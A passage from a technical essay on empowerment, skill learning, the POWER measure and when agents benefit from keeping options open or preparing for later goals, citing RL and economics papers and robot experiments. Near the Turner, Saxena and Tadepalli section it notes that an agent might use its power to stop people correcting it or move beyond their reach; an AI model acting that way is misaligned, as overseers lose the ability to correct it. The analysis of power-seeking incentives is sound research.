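Eysenbach and colleagues prove that a set of skills with maximal mutual information generally doesn't contain everything an agent might need. Each skill in use must lie at the same distance from the average, and each such requirement further restricts where the average can be. In a world with n states, there can therefore be at most n distinct skills, unless the corners happen to lie at equal distances. The polytope can have far more corners, up to the number of actions raised to the power n. With ten states and four actions, it can have about a million corners, but the limit on distinct skills is still ten. Adding codes beyond that limit produces duplicate skills.

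A small example shows how a skill drops out. An agent has three actions, which lead to three rooms with these probabilities:

| Action | Red room | Blue room | Green room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Action 3 is the best way to reach the green room, so it is a corner of the polytope. But mutual information is largest when the agent uses actions 1 and 2 half the time each and never uses action 3, so an agent that maximised it would never learn the best policy for the green room. With that mix, actions 1 and 2 each lie 0.45 bits from the average, and action 3 lies only 0.06 bits away.

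An agent trained to reach each room equally often would learn all three actions. It would transmit 0.31 bits, less than the potential empowerment of 0.45 bits, even though it would reach its goals as well as possible. On the six-room map, perfect goal-reaching and maximal effective empowerment coincide because every move succeeds. When some outcomes are hard to control, the two objectives can require different behaviour from the same starting state.

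Eysenbach and colleagues show that goal-conditioned training, which rewards an agent for one state at a time, also misses some optimal policies. For example, the best policy for a reward of 2 in one state and 1 in another may not be the best policy for any single goal.

Eysenbach and colleagues also prove a positive result. In their setting, an adversary picks a reward function after training, and the agent must adapt to it. The agent's loss combines the return it still misses with the divergence between its new occupancy measure and the one it started from. The starting point with the smallest worst-case loss is the average occupancy measure of the skills with maximal mutual information. However, the proof assumes that the agent can adjust its occupancy measure directly, without exploring to learn how its actions affect where it goes. They call this model of adaptation somewhat unrealistic.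 The result therefore identifies a precise sense in which skill learning is good preparation, but does not establish that ordinary reinforcement learning would benefit in the same way.

### Training a second policy

Computing the radius exactly is feasible only in small worlds. *Scaling Empowered Agents* describes an algorithm for larger ones, which Ji and colleagues call SEE, for Skills Estimate Empowerment. It trains a set of skills and a separate potential-empowerment policy, and each episode uses both:

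1. The potential-empowerment policy acts for 100 steps. The state that it has reached by then is the switch state.
2. The agent draws a random code and follows the corresponding skill until the episode ends.
3. A classifier learns to identify the code from a starting state and a later one, and its score is the reward for the skills.
4. A value network predicts how much of this reward the skills would earn from a given state. The average prediction over eight random codes becomes the potential-empowerment policy's reward for being in that state.

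The average is useful because it is a lower bound on the effective empowerment of the skills, provided that the value predictions are correct and the score is properly normalised. Effective empowerment can't exceed the potential empowerment of the state, but the estimate should move closer to that potential as the skills improve. Ji and colleagues prove that alternating updates to the classifier and the skills never reduces the mutual information if the classifier is exact, but they note that this condition fails with neural networks.

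The classifier's score has the same form as METRA's reward, but it compares states that may be many steps apart. The reward is a bound on mutual information only if it also subtracts the term that METRA leaves out, but that term discourages the skills from moving far. SEE therefore omits the term for the first 30 per cent of training, phases it in over the next 50 per cent, and applies it fully for the final 20 per cent. This lets the skills spread out before the estimate becomes a measure of empowerment.

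In continuous tasks, Ji and colleagues add random noise to the states the classifier receives, so that the skills can't earn a high reward through tiny movements. They also choose which variables count as outcomes, which strongly affects what the agent seeks.

### What the trained agents did

They tested SEE in four settings. In Ant, a simulated four-legged robot is in a walled arena with a ball. AntSoccer uses the same robot and arena but counts only the ball's position. In BuilderBench, a gripper can push three cubes around. Craftax-Classic is a fast version of Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game in the style of Minecraft, with 17 actions and 22 achievements such as collecting wood or defeating a zombie.

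| Setting | What counts as an outcome | What the potential-empowerment policy learned | What the skills then did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | All 42 features of the state | Walk to the centre of the arena | Walk off in different directions |
| AntSoccer | Position of the ball | Walk to the ball | Kick or dribble it in different directions |
| BuilderBench | Positions of the three cubes | Move the gripper close to the cubes | Knock them in different directions |
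| Craftax-Classic | The agent's inventory | Gather materials, build a crafting table and make tools | Mine, build and craft further tools |

Ji and colleagues say that the agent builds up empowerment under one policy and uses it under the other. Where the agent goes depends heavily on the choice of outcomes. Ant and AntSoccer have the same arena and robot body, but the robot goes to the middle of the floor in Ant and to the ball in AntSoccer.

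For comparison, the experiments included two earlier methods that also train a policy to seek empowerment. Mohamed and Rezende's method infers action sequences from their results. LatentGCE learns a simplified model of the world in which it can calculate the capacity directly. In Ant, neither method's agent moved much. In AntSoccer, the LatentGCE agent sometimes reached the ball but then kicked it into a corner, where the agent should have less control over it. In BuilderBench, both methods' agents disturbed the cubes but did not stay near them.

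The comparison used five training runs each for SEE and LatentGCE and three for Mohamed and Rezende's method, with 128 test environments per run. SEE clearly did better, but the other two methods were at some disadvantage. Both measure the effect of fixed action sequences, over 30 steps for Mohamed and Rezende's method and 100 for LatentGCE, whereas SEE uses reactive skills. Ji and colleagues also had to write most of the code for the other two methods, because no complete public version existed.

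In Craftax-Classic, the SEE agent reached 7 or 8 of the 22 achievements per episode, averaged over five training runs, after a billion steps with no reward from the game. The best earlier method for exploring without rewards had reached about 5.5, according to published results that Ji and colleagues cite. The SEE figure counts achievements over the whole episode, in which the potential-empowerment policy controls only the first 100 steps and a skill controls up to 900 more. Ji and colleagues show one episode in detail. In it, the agent collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword before the switch to a skill. Different skills then made a pickaxe, planted a sapling, collected stone, built a furnace and defeated an enemy.

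The achievement count is a poor measure of how strongly the agent seeks control, because exploring better is evidently different from seeking empowerment better, even in this game. When the agent trained without the normalising term the whole time, it reached more than nine achievements, but its value estimates no longer measured a bound on empowerment. It reached far fewer achievements when the term was included from the start.

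Early in training, agents surrounded themselves with plants and crafting tables, which Ji and colleagues describe as building houses for protection from enemies at night. They found examples in all five training runs, although they picked the episodes to show. Agents also learned to dodge or kill zombies and skeletons, as expected if death means zero empowerment. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but did not learn the more complex crafting.

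This is some evidence that seeking empowerment leads to gathering resources, but the experiment defined outcomes as changes in the inventory. An agent whose control is measured over 12 inventory features has a direct reason to collect things and to make tools that let it collect more. The survival behaviour is less closely tied to the definition, because health was not a measured outcome. Ji and colleagues had a sensible reason to leave it out, since an agent empowered over its own health might learn a skill for getting hurt.

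Their other tests show that an estimate in bits can easily mislead. With a more flexible classifier, the estimated empowerment in Ant went up while the robot's behaviour got worse. In AntSoccer, SEE with this classifier moved the ball through 280 of the arena's 576 cells during training, compared with 539 for standard SEE. In Ant, a classifier that took full account of the starting state learned to recognise tiny movements, and the robot hardly moved under the potential-empowerment policy.

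### When the two policies train apart

An ablation by Ji and colleagues bears directly on whether learning to exercise control also teaches an agent where to find it. They removed the mid-episode switch between the potential-empowerment policy and the skills. Instead, the policy ran in a quarter of the episodes and the skills in the other three quarters, with every episode beginning from the original starting state.

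The skills still learned useful behaviour from that state. But the potential-empowerment policy no longer worked reliably, even though it still had an explicit reward for finding control. It ended far from the centre in Ant, from the ball in AntSoccer and from the cubes in BuilderBench, and it collected few achievements in Craftax-Classic. This version had three training runs in each setting. The policy probably became unreliable because the skills had no practice from the states it visited, so their value estimates there were poor. The switch is meant to give the skills that practice.

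This counts against the idea that an agent acquires a drive for control just by becoming skilful. Skills trained from one starting state don't necessarily contain good information about how much control other states offer. Even if they did, something would still have to make the agent move to the states that offer more. In SEE, a separate reward does this, and it trains a policy that has no goal of its own.

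A goal-conditioned agent may have better information. It usually practises from many states, because it passes through them on the way to its goals, and it often learns a value for each pair of state and goal. If those values were perfect, their average over the six goals on the map would rank R above L, as empowerment does. But an agent that knows its goal doesn't need the average. If its goal is A, it enters L, because the value for reaching A is 1 from L and 0 from R.

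SEE's design does not rule out that a single policy could come to seek control. Ji and colleagues did not test a goal-conditioned agent. They also left out ordinary skill-learning methods as baselines, on the grounds that these train from a fixed distribution of starting states and have no potential-empowerment policy to compare. A neural network trained on many goals could still develop a general tendency to move towards central states, perhaps because such states lie on the way to so many of its goals. The mathematics shows that the training objective does not reward this tendency when the goal is known and the tendency does not help to reach it.

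Training on many goals can teach an agent how to gain control. If some goals in the grid with the key are behind the lock, a goal-conditioned agent has to learn to fetch the key, and it will do so whenever its goal is there. When its goal is in the open part of the grid, fetching the key only delays it. A potential-empowerment policy fetches the key in both cases. The goal-conditioned agent would have a reason to do the same if it had to decide about the key before learning its goal.

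## Why the time at which the goal becomes known matters

The goal revelation time is the step at which the agent learns which goal it must pursue. Changing it can make an agent that ignored its options start to protect them, even if the goal prior and the reward for success stay the same.

### Choosing a branch without a goal

Suppose the six rooms are equally likely goals, and the agent at S learns its goal just after its first move. It can reach four of the rooms from R and the other two from L, so it succeeds with probability 2/3 if it enters R and 1/3 if it enters L. Its best policy is therefore to enter R every time. An agent that knows its goal from the start can choose the side that leads to it, so it enters L a third of the time and always succeeds.

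R loses its advantage if the agent learns its goal even later. An agent that has already entered a room when it learns its goal has a one in six chance of being in the right place, whichever branch it took. Keeping options open helps only if the agent doesn't yet know its goal and will learn it in time to act on it.

Suppose that reaching the goal is worth 1 and that passing through L also earns a guaranteed reward c. Going through L is then worth 1/3 + c, so the agent switches to L when c exceeds 1/3. An agent that knows its goal is C gives up certain success by entering L, so it would do so only if c exceeded 1.

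A smaller reward is enough to make the agent choose L if it might not learn its goal in time. Suppose it learns the goal after its first move with probability p, and otherwise learns it too late. Its probability of success is then 1/6 + p/2 if it chooses R and 1/6 + p/6 if it chooses L, a difference of p/3. With p = 0.3, it will choose L for any reward above 0.1.

The goal prior can also reverse the choice. If room A is the goal with probability 1/2 and each of the other rooms with probability 1/10, an agent that learns its goal after the first move succeeds 60 per cent of the time through L and 40 per cent through R. It therefore always enters L, although R leads to twice as many rooms and has twice the empowerment. The agent chooses the move with the best chance of success under the prior, and the number of rooms matters only because a uniform prior makes each room equally likely to be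 the goal.

### Waiting for the goal

So far the agent has had to move. Suppose it can also wait at S, and that it learns its goal one step later whether it waits or moves. Waiting is then the best way to preserve its options, because all six rooms stay in reach and it can go straight to the right one once it knows the goal. Its average success rises from 2/3 to 1.

Waiting makes a success worth less if the agent discounts later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a success that comes one step later is worth 0.9, which still beats the 2/3 the agent can expect from R. It would stop waiting only if γ were below 2/3. The wait may also last longer than one step. If the agent has a fixed chance of learning its goal at each step and γ is 0.9, waiting at S is best as long as that chance is above about 2.4 per cent. Below that, the agent does better to pick a branch and guess, because the delay loses more reward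 than keeping its options open gains.

Economists call what the agent gains by waiting quasi-option value. The OECD defines this as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, and traces the idea to two 1974 papers, one by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and one by Claude Henry. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and the chance to learn more, all of which are present on the map. If the agent could go back from L to S, a wrong first move would only delay it. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) compares the idea with Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's theory of business investment, in which option value is also positive under uncertainty and irreversibility.

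Learning its goal late can therefore make an agent either acquire things or stay still, depending on where the options are. In the grid with the key, the agent has to fetch the key to bring more of the grid within reach, while on the map it can already reach everything from S. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, give the example of an Uber driver who has no customer yet and drives to a place from which many likely customers are quick to reach. A restaurant similarly prepares for a range of orders before anyone has sat down.

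### Larger menus and uncertain tastes

In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, the economist David Kreps (1979) studies a more general form of this kind of choice, in which a person chooses a menu today and one item from it later. He considers people who find every menu at least as good as any part of it, and who may strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone. He proves that such a person behaves as if she were uncertain about her future tastes.

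Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, restate his conditions. The person ranks all menus consistently, and adding items never makes a menu worse. If adding certain items to a menu makes no difference to her, adding them to a larger version of that menu makes no difference either. Any ranking that meets these conditions has the form

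V(M) = Σ max Uₖ(b), summed over possible tastes k, where the maximum is over items b in the menu M.

Under each taste, the person picks her favourite item from the menu, and V adds up how much she likes these favourites.

Each branch on the map can be treated as a menu of rooms, and each possible goal as a taste. Let Uₖ(b) be the probability of goal k if b is the room for that goal, and 0 otherwise. Then V(M) is the agent's probability of success if it learns its goal after choosing menu M, which is 1/3 for L and 2/3 for R. With only one taste, V(M) is the value of the favourite item, so a menu of two items is worth no more than the better item alone. Dekel and colleagues point out that a person who knows what she will want places no value on flexibility, and the same is true of an agent that knows its goal.

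Kreps's theorem also works in the other direction, where it is easier to misread. Anyone who meets his conditions acts as if she were uncertain, whether or not she is. Dekel and colleagues give the example of someone who just prefers longer menus to shorter ones. With three dishes, at least two quite different sets of tastes would explain her choices:

| Dish | Value under the first set of three tastes | Value under the second set of three tastes |
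|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 2 |

Under the first set, V is 4 for any single dish, 5 for any two and 6 for all three. Under the second set, it is 3, 5 and 6. In both cases, V is higher for longer menus.

When there is no noise, a potential-empowerment policy also ranks menus by size, because empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of reachable states. The policy therefore meets Kreps's conditions, although it has no goal and will never receive one. So seeing an agent enter R every time doesn't show whether it expects a goal or seeks control for its own sake.

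Dekel and colleagues narrow down the possible tastes by putting lotteries on the menu. Suppose a menu offers dish 1 and a coin toss between dishes 2 and 3, and we add a coin toss between dishes 1 and 2. V stays at 5 under the first set of tastes but rises from 4.5 to 5 under the second, because a person with one of those tastes would prefer the new coin toss to both existing options. Dekel and colleagues prove that if every future taste ranks lotteries by expected utility, a person's choices among menus of lotteries determine her set of tastes essentially uniquely.

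Her choices still don't reveal how likely she thinks each taste is, because doubling the values under one taste and halving its probability would leave every choice the same. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, addresses this by letting the choice of menu depend on information she receives about the world. Sadowski and Krishna (2014), in *Dynamic preference for flexibility*, identify both a person's changing beliefs about her tastes and her discount factor from choices over time. The designer of a trained agent doesn't have to infer the probabilities or values from its choices, having set the goal prior and the reward.

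### POWER as an average over rewards

Average success on the map works for goals that are single rooms. To cover any reward function, we can average the best return that the agent could get from a state. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define POWER in this way. Let D be a distribution over reward functions R that attach a number to each state, and let V*_R(s) be the expected return of an optimal policy for R that starts from s. Then

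POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[ V*_R(s) − R(s) ], averaged over reward functions R from D.

The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The discounted weights of all later steps add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step.

Suppose D picks one of the six rooms at random and rewards the agent with 1 for every step it spends there. A goal room next to the agent contributes 1 to the average, so POWER is 2/3 at R and 1/3 at L. At S it is γ, because the agent can reach every room but each is one step further away. For γ below 2/3, S has less POWER than R, so such an agent would no longer wait.

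Turner and colleagues mostly use a different distribution, in which each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can't leave its state gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose between two permanent states gets the better of two draws, which averages 2/3, and one that can choose among k permanent states averages k/(k + 1). The table compares both versions of POWER with empowerment for a patient agent (γ close to 1).

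| State | Two-step empowerment | POWER, one rewarded room | POWER, independent random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 2.58 bits | 1 | 6/7 |
| R | 2 bits | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| L | 1 bit | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Any final room | 0 bits | 1/6 | 1/2 |

The theorem in the 2019 paper is about how many reward functions make a given move optimal, although the paper's title could suggest that an optimal agent wants POWER. Whenever a reward function makes L the better move from S, swapping the rewards of L and R, of A and C, and of B and D makes R the better move. R is therefore optimal for at least as many arrangements of the same rewards as L is. Turner and colleagues prove the same for any fork where one side contains a copy of the other.

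In all these cases the agent knows its reward from the start. The tendency is a property of the collection of reward functions, as it is when an agent with a known, uniformly drawn goal enters R twice as often as L.

Turner and colleagues also construct a world in which the move towards more POWER is usually the wrong one. One move leads to a state where the agent can choose among three endings, so its POWER is 3/4. The other leads to a state with only two of those endings, so its POWER is 2/3. An agent that knows its reward makes the first move only when the ending missing from the second state is the best one, which happens one time in three. An agent that had to move before learning its reward would always make the first move.

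### Average value and distinguishable outcomes

Both measures give S the highest score and the final rooms the lowest, but POWER averages how well the agent could do, while empowerment measures how many distinct outcomes it could reliably bring about. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes empowerment as a measure of possibility rather than actual reward.

The difference affects the agent's decisions when it faces a gamble. Suppose it must choose between keeping three rooms for certain and a coin toss that leaves it with either one room or all six. Its empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits with the three rooms and averages 1.29 bits with the coin toss, so an agent that maximised expected empowerment would keep the three rooms. But if it will later receive one of six equally likely goals, its chance of success is 50 per cent with the three rooms and 58 per cent with the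 coin toss. Each additional room adds the same amount to expected success but less and less to empowerment, which is logarithmic. A choice like this could distinguish an agent that maximises expected empowerment from one that maximises expected success, even if both always prefer R to L.

When outcomes are noisy, removing an action can lower POWER without changing empowerment. In the earlier example with red, blue and green rooms, removing the third action leaves empowerment unchanged. But if the three rooms are equally likely goals, removing it lowers the agent's best average success from 60 to 57 per cent.

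Turner and colleagues also object that empowerment requires a choice of horizon. In one of their examples, a state's empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so it does not converge as the horizon grows. Their other objection is that empowerment is calculated separately for each time step. Suppose an agent enters one of two middle rooms and then one of two end rooms. In one world, each middle room leads only to its own end room, while in another, each leads to both. Empowerment is 1 bit at either step in both worlds, although only the second lets the agent choose its middle and end rooms independently. If there could be rewards in both the middle and end rooms, the second world is better, and POWER is higher there.

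Turner and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment could be fixed by measuring the information that actions carry about a whole trajectory. Ji and colleagues use a version based on discounted occupancy measures, which removes the arbitrary horizon. This version still gives these two worlds the same value, because it measures information about a single future state.

Empowerment has the advantage of not requiring a distribution over rewards. POWER can change completely with that distribution, just as average success can with the goal prior. This dependence helps when predicting what a goal-conditioned agent will do before it learns its goal, because the agent's behaviour also changes with the prior.

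POWER as defined above also assumes that the agent can find an optimal policy for every reward. Turner and colleagues note that there is a policy under which the reader buys a winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that the reader has the power to win. They therefore define a second version, which averages the returns of the policies the agent actually has for each reward. This version relates to POWER roughly as effective empowerment relates to potential empowerment.

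The second version is the relevant one for trained agents. Suppose an agent at L reaches A or B 90 per cent of the time when either is its goal, but an agent at R reaches C, D, E or F only 40 per cent of the time. If all six goals are equally likely and the agent learns its goal only after choosing between L and R, then L gives an average success rate of 30 per cent and R gives 27 per cent, ignoring goals reached by accident. The agent should enter L until it gets better at using R.

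### A reward that stays hidden until a random time

In the calculations on the map, the agent learned its goal at a fixed step. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli prove a general result for a random revelation time. In their setup, a human knows the true reward function R, which is drawn from a distribution D. An AI assistant knows only D until step t, when the human tells it R. The time t is random, and the assistant cannot affect it. From step t onwards, the assistant follows an optimal policy for R. They call the policy it follows before then its prefix policy, and ask what that policy should be.

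For a given prefix policy, the expected return is

E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + … + γᵗ⁻¹R(sₜ₋₁) + γᵗV*_R(sₜ) ].

Before step t, the assistant's behaviour can't depend on R, so we can replace each R(s) with the average reward R̄(s). At step t, the definition of POWER tells us that the average of V*_R(sₜ) is R̄(sₜ) + (γ/(1 − γ)) · POWER(sₜ). Substituting both and multiplying by 1 − γ gives

(1 − γ) · E[ Σ γⁱ R̄(sᵢ), summed from i = 0 to t ] + E[ γᵗ⁺¹ POWER(sₜ) ].

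The assistant should therefore balance the average reward it collects while it waits against its POWER when it learns the true reward. On the map with t = 1, the average reward is zero at S, L and R, so only POWER matters and the agent enters R. A reward for passing through L would count toward the average reward, because the agent receives it whatever the goal turns out to be. If the average reward is the same in every state, as it is with independent random rewards, the best prefix policy depends only on POWER.

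Only the state at step t, when the assistant learns R, contributes POWER. The assistant gets no credit for passing through powerful states earlier, whereas a potential-empowerment policy earns its reward at every step. If the assistant knew that t was far off, it could collect average reward for most of that time and move to a powerful state just before t.

It can't plan this way if it has the same chance p of learning R at every step, starting from step 1. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli recommend this geometric distribution when the designer knows only the average delay, 1/p. It has no memory, so the assistant doesn't need to keep track of how long it has waited. The probability that it is still waiting after step i is (1 − p)ⁱ, and the probability that it learns R at exactly step i is p(1 − p)ⁱ⁻¹. Collecting the terms for each step shows that the best prefix policy is an ordinary optimal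 policy for the reward

R′(s) = (1 − p) · R̄(s) + p · E[ V*_R(s) ],

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ in place of γ. The average value in the second term is POWER again, apart from the scaling and the reward of the current state.

Even a small p can give the second term a lot of weight, because V*_R adds up rewards over many steps. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, V*_R can be as large as 100. If p is 0.01, the second term can reach 1, about as much as the first. The balance shifts towards POWER roughly when the expected delay, 1/p, becomes shorter than the agent's planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ).

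If D picks a state at random and rewards only that state, the theorem describes an agent waiting for a goal. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli note that this agent's objective is approximately the one in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020). To make an agent cautious, that paper gives it an extra reward for staying able to reach every possible goal state.

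As p approaches 0, the assistant expects never to learn the true reward. R′ becomes the average reward R̄, with no contribution from POWER. On the map, the average reward is 1/6 in every room, so L and R are equally good.

As p approaches 1, the assistant is almost certain to learn R after its first move. The discount factor (1 − p)γ shrinks towards zero, so only the next state matters, and R′ becomes the average optimal value of that state. In this case, the agent always enters R.

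The result changes abruptly if the assistant learns R at step 0, before it has moved. It then never uses its prefix policy, so every prefix policy is equally good. Ordinary goal-conditioned training works this way, because the policy receives g together with its first state. The training objective does not depend on what the agent would do without a goal, so it gives the agent no reason to learn to keep options open for a goal it has not yet received.

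The theorem describes the best possible behaviour, which Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli stress is different from knowing how to train an agent to behave that way. They also warn that more POWER isn't always desirable. Their proof assumes that the assistant can't influence when it learns the true reward. In a shared environment, an agent might use its POWER to stop people from correcting it, or move too far away for them to reach easily.

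## Which training arrangements reward preparing for later goals

An agent that knows its current goal may still not know its next one. If it will pursue the next goal in the same world, it can gain by leaving that world in a state that makes the next goal easier to reach, much as an agent waiting for its first goal gains by entering R. Whether training teaches it to do this depends on whether the return extends to rewards from later goals.

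Suppose a robot can finish its present task in two ways. The quick way takes 2 minutes, and the next task is then expected to take 5. The careful way takes 3 minutes, and the next task is then expected to take 2. The robot picks the quick way if the designer scores it only on the time the present task takes, but it picks the careful way if the score covers both tasks, because the expected total is 5 minutes instead of 7.

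The careful way can be better even if the next task counts for less than the current one. If the next task has weight w, the careful way is better when 3 + 2w < 2 + 5w, which means w > 1/3. The weight could be a discount or the probability that there is a next task. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 per step, the robot takes the careful way if the next task is at most ten steps away, and the quick way otherwise.

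### Where the return stops

*Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) distinguishes an episodic set-up, in which the agent goes through independent episodes, from a continuing one, in which it has one uninterrupted stream of experience. Ordinary goal-conditioned training is episodic. The agent receives a goal and pursues it for a while, and then the designer resets the world. The reset undoes the agent's changes to the world, so the agent gains nothing by preparing for later goals.

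Without the reset, the agent starts each task wherever the last one left it, but that alone doesn't reward preparation. Policy-gradient methods, a common family of algorithms, make an action more likely if the return that followed it was better than expected. If the designer counts rewards only up to the end of the task, the quick way returns −2 and the careful way −3, so training favours the quick way. The agent then begins its next task in a worse state and may learn to cope with it, but no update links the lost reward to the action that caused it.

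Many algorithms also learn an estimate V(s, g) of the return from state s under goal g, and use it to stand in for rewards that have not yet arrived. When goal g gives way to goal g′, the designer has three choices for the value that the last action should receive:

- r, which ignores everything after the boundary;
- r + γV(s′, g), which continues as if the old goal still applied;
- r + γV(s′, g′), which counts what the new goal is worth from the state the agent has reached.

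Only the last of these rewards the agent for ending in a state that is good for the next goal. Averaged over possible next goals, its second term is γE[V(s′, g′)]. In the theorem of Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, an assistant waiting for its reward function acts on the same kind of average.

According to *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026), Pardo and colleagues showed that value estimates become biased if training treats an artificial time limit as a genuine ending. Continuing the estimate past the limit under the old goal removes that bias. This correction gives the agent no credit for the next goal, so it does not reward preparing for that goal, although it can easily look as if it does.

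| Arrangement | Does earlier behaviour affect the next start? | Does the return reach past the current goal? |
|---|---|---|
| One goal, then a reset | No | No |
| Goal changes mid-episode, one return for the whole episode | Yes | Yes, until the episode ends |
| Successive tasks without resets, one return per task | Yes | No |
| Successive tasks without resets, one continuing return | Yes | Yes, with discounting |
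| Language-model session, each request scored separately | Yes | No |
| Language-model session, all requests scored together | Yes | Yes, until the session ends |

Selection among trained agents can favor preparation even when the return does not reward it. If a designer trains several agents with a separate return for each task and keeps the one that performs best overall on a long sequence of tasks, that agent may well be one that happens to leave its surroundings in good order for later tasks.

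### A goal that changes on the way

On the six-room map, suppose the agent is at S and its goal is room A. After its first move, with probability q, a new goal drawn evenly from the six rooms replaces A. If the return includes the new goal, the agent succeeds with probability 1 − q + q/3 through L and 2q/3 through R. It should enter R when q is above 3/4, even though it can't reach A from there. If the return stops when the goal changes, L is worth 1 − q and R is worth nothing, so the agent should enter L for any q below 1.

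A much smaller chance of change matters when both routes serve the current goal equally well. If the first goal is the seventh room, which opens off both L and R, the agent succeeds with probability 1 − q + q/3 through L and 1 − q + 2q/3 through R. R is better for any q above zero, so even an occasional change of goal rewards the agent for keeping its options open.

### What preparation is worth to a planning robot

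Researchers at George Mason University have measured how much a robot can save by considering tasks it does not yet have. Their robots plan with a model of the world, so the designers can write the later task directly into the objective. In the version that Dhakal, Talukder and Stein (2023) proposed in *Anticipatory Planning*, the robot chooses the end state s′ that completes its current task and minimises

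C(s₀, s′) + Σ P(τ′) · C(s′, τ′), summed over possible next tasks τ′.

The first term is the cost of getting from the present state s₀ to s′. The second, the anticipatory cost, is the average cost of one further task from s′. P corresponds to the goal prior. The robot plans only one task ahead because longer sequences take too much computation.

Planning even one task ahead takes a lot of computation, since the robot would have to solve every possible task from every end state it considers. Dhakal and colleagues calculated the anticipatory cost in advance for about 50,000 states and trained a graph neural network, which represents objects and places as linked nodes, to predict it. When a task arrives, the robot finds the lowest-cost plan, considers other places to put the objects it moves, and picks the end state with the lowest sum of plan cost and anticipatory cost. If it has no task, it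 can prepare by searching for a state with a low anticipatory cost. The experiments don't count the cost of this preparation.

The 2023 tests used coloured blocks in a two-dimensional world, although the motivating example was a household robot clearing a table. *Anticipatory Planning for Performant Long-Lived Robot in Large-Scale Home-Like Environments* (Talukder, Arnob and Stein, 2024) moved to household experiments, with 500 simulated homes and 500 restaurants. *Anticipatory Task and Motion Planning* (Dhakal, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to the exact positions of objects. In its tests, a robot had to reach objects that blocked one another, or put mugs, bottles and bowls into a cabinet and take them out.

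The table gives the average cost per task in each setting. Costs in different rows are not comparable.

| Setting | One task at a time | Anticipatory planning | Preparation, then one task at a time | Preparation, then anticipatory planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 827.8 | 785.1 | 779.0 | 735.9 |
| Homes | 260.1 | 246.1 | 155.7 | 154.5 |
| Restaurants | 1139.1 | 780.6 | 727.9 | 654.7 |
| Movable obstacles | 56.1 | 37.8 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
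| Cabinet | 283.2 | 235.8 | 267.7 | 219.9 |

Anticipatory planning alone saved 5 per cent in the homes and 31 per cent in the restaurants. Talukder and colleagues attribute the small saving in the homes to the tasks, which only involved putting an object somewhere, so one task had little effect on another. Restaurant tasks included washing, filling and serving, which gave the robot more ways to help or hinder its later work. For example, it could serve water in a cup, or put more effort into cleaning and filling a jar, which made later tasks easier.

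With the movable obstacles, preparation left the objects in rough rings, where the robot could reach each one without moving another. Anticipating later tasks then gave no further benefit. In the cabinet, a robot that prepared but then planned one task at a time gradually lost the benefit of preparing, because it put things back without considering what tasks might come next. Dhakal and colleagues also demonstrated the method on a real robot, which grouped coloured cylinders so that it could later take out the red ones without moving the others.

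The savings in the last two columns would shrink if we counted the robot's preparation. A later paper, *Courteous Anticipation* (Talukder, Phillips and Stein, 2026), gives some idea of how much. It adds up the anticipatory costs of all the robots that share a space. In a simulated restaurant, an idle cleaning robot had up to 100 seconds after every two tasks to get the space ready for a cook and a server. The average time per task fell from 507 to 263 seconds, or to 313 seconds if we include the cleaner's whole budget of 50 seconds per task.

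The cleaner prepares for the tasks it expects. When clearing a table alone, it leaves a dirty bowl on the nearest counter, but if a cook is present, it washes the bowl and stores it near the stove. In the three-robot restaurant, anticipating every robot's tasks reduced cost by 20.5 per cent compared with planning one task at a time, and by 6.7 per cent compared with having each robot anticipate only its own tasks.

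These robots are preparing for a particular set of tasks, which is different from seeking empowerment. Sorting a cabinet by type makes it easier to unload all the bowls, but the robot could eventually produce the same arrangements from an unsorted cabinet. The 2024 experiments also assume that a robot's tasks come from the distribution it trained on. The designers put the anticipatory cost into the objective, so the results show that preparation helps but don't show that an agent would learn to prepare from ordinary rewards.

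### Robots that start where they stopped

A simulator can be reset automatically, but with a real robot a person usually has to put everything back. Reset-free robot learning tries to avoid that work. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* describes one approach, which is to arrange the tasks so that completing one sets up another. A robot might alternate between putting a cup on a shelf and taking it down. Because the designer chose tasks that prepare for each other, the robot can succeed without learning to prepare for anything itself.

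In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained two existing robot models, OpenVLA and SpatialVLA, which act on camera images and written instructions. A simulated arm had 80 steps to put a given object on a given receptacle. Then the instruction changed, and the next task began with the objects where the previous one had left them. The training objective adds up discounted reward across all the tasks, and the published pseudocode has no step that cuts the return when the instruction changes. With a discount factor of 0.99, reward at the start of the next task has a weight of about 0.45 at the start of the current one. As written, the objective therefore rewards leaving the objects in positions that make the next task easier.

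The robots did not learn to keep objects within reach. OpenVLA and SpatialVLA both reached a success rate of 65 per cent with a reset before every task, but with a reset only every 32 tasks, OpenVLA fell to 0 per cent and SpatialVLA to 2 per cent. Objects scattered over the table and some ended up out of reach, after which the robot could earn no reward and had little to learn from. An incentive to prepare for later tasks evidently has little effect on an agent that can't yet do the tasks.

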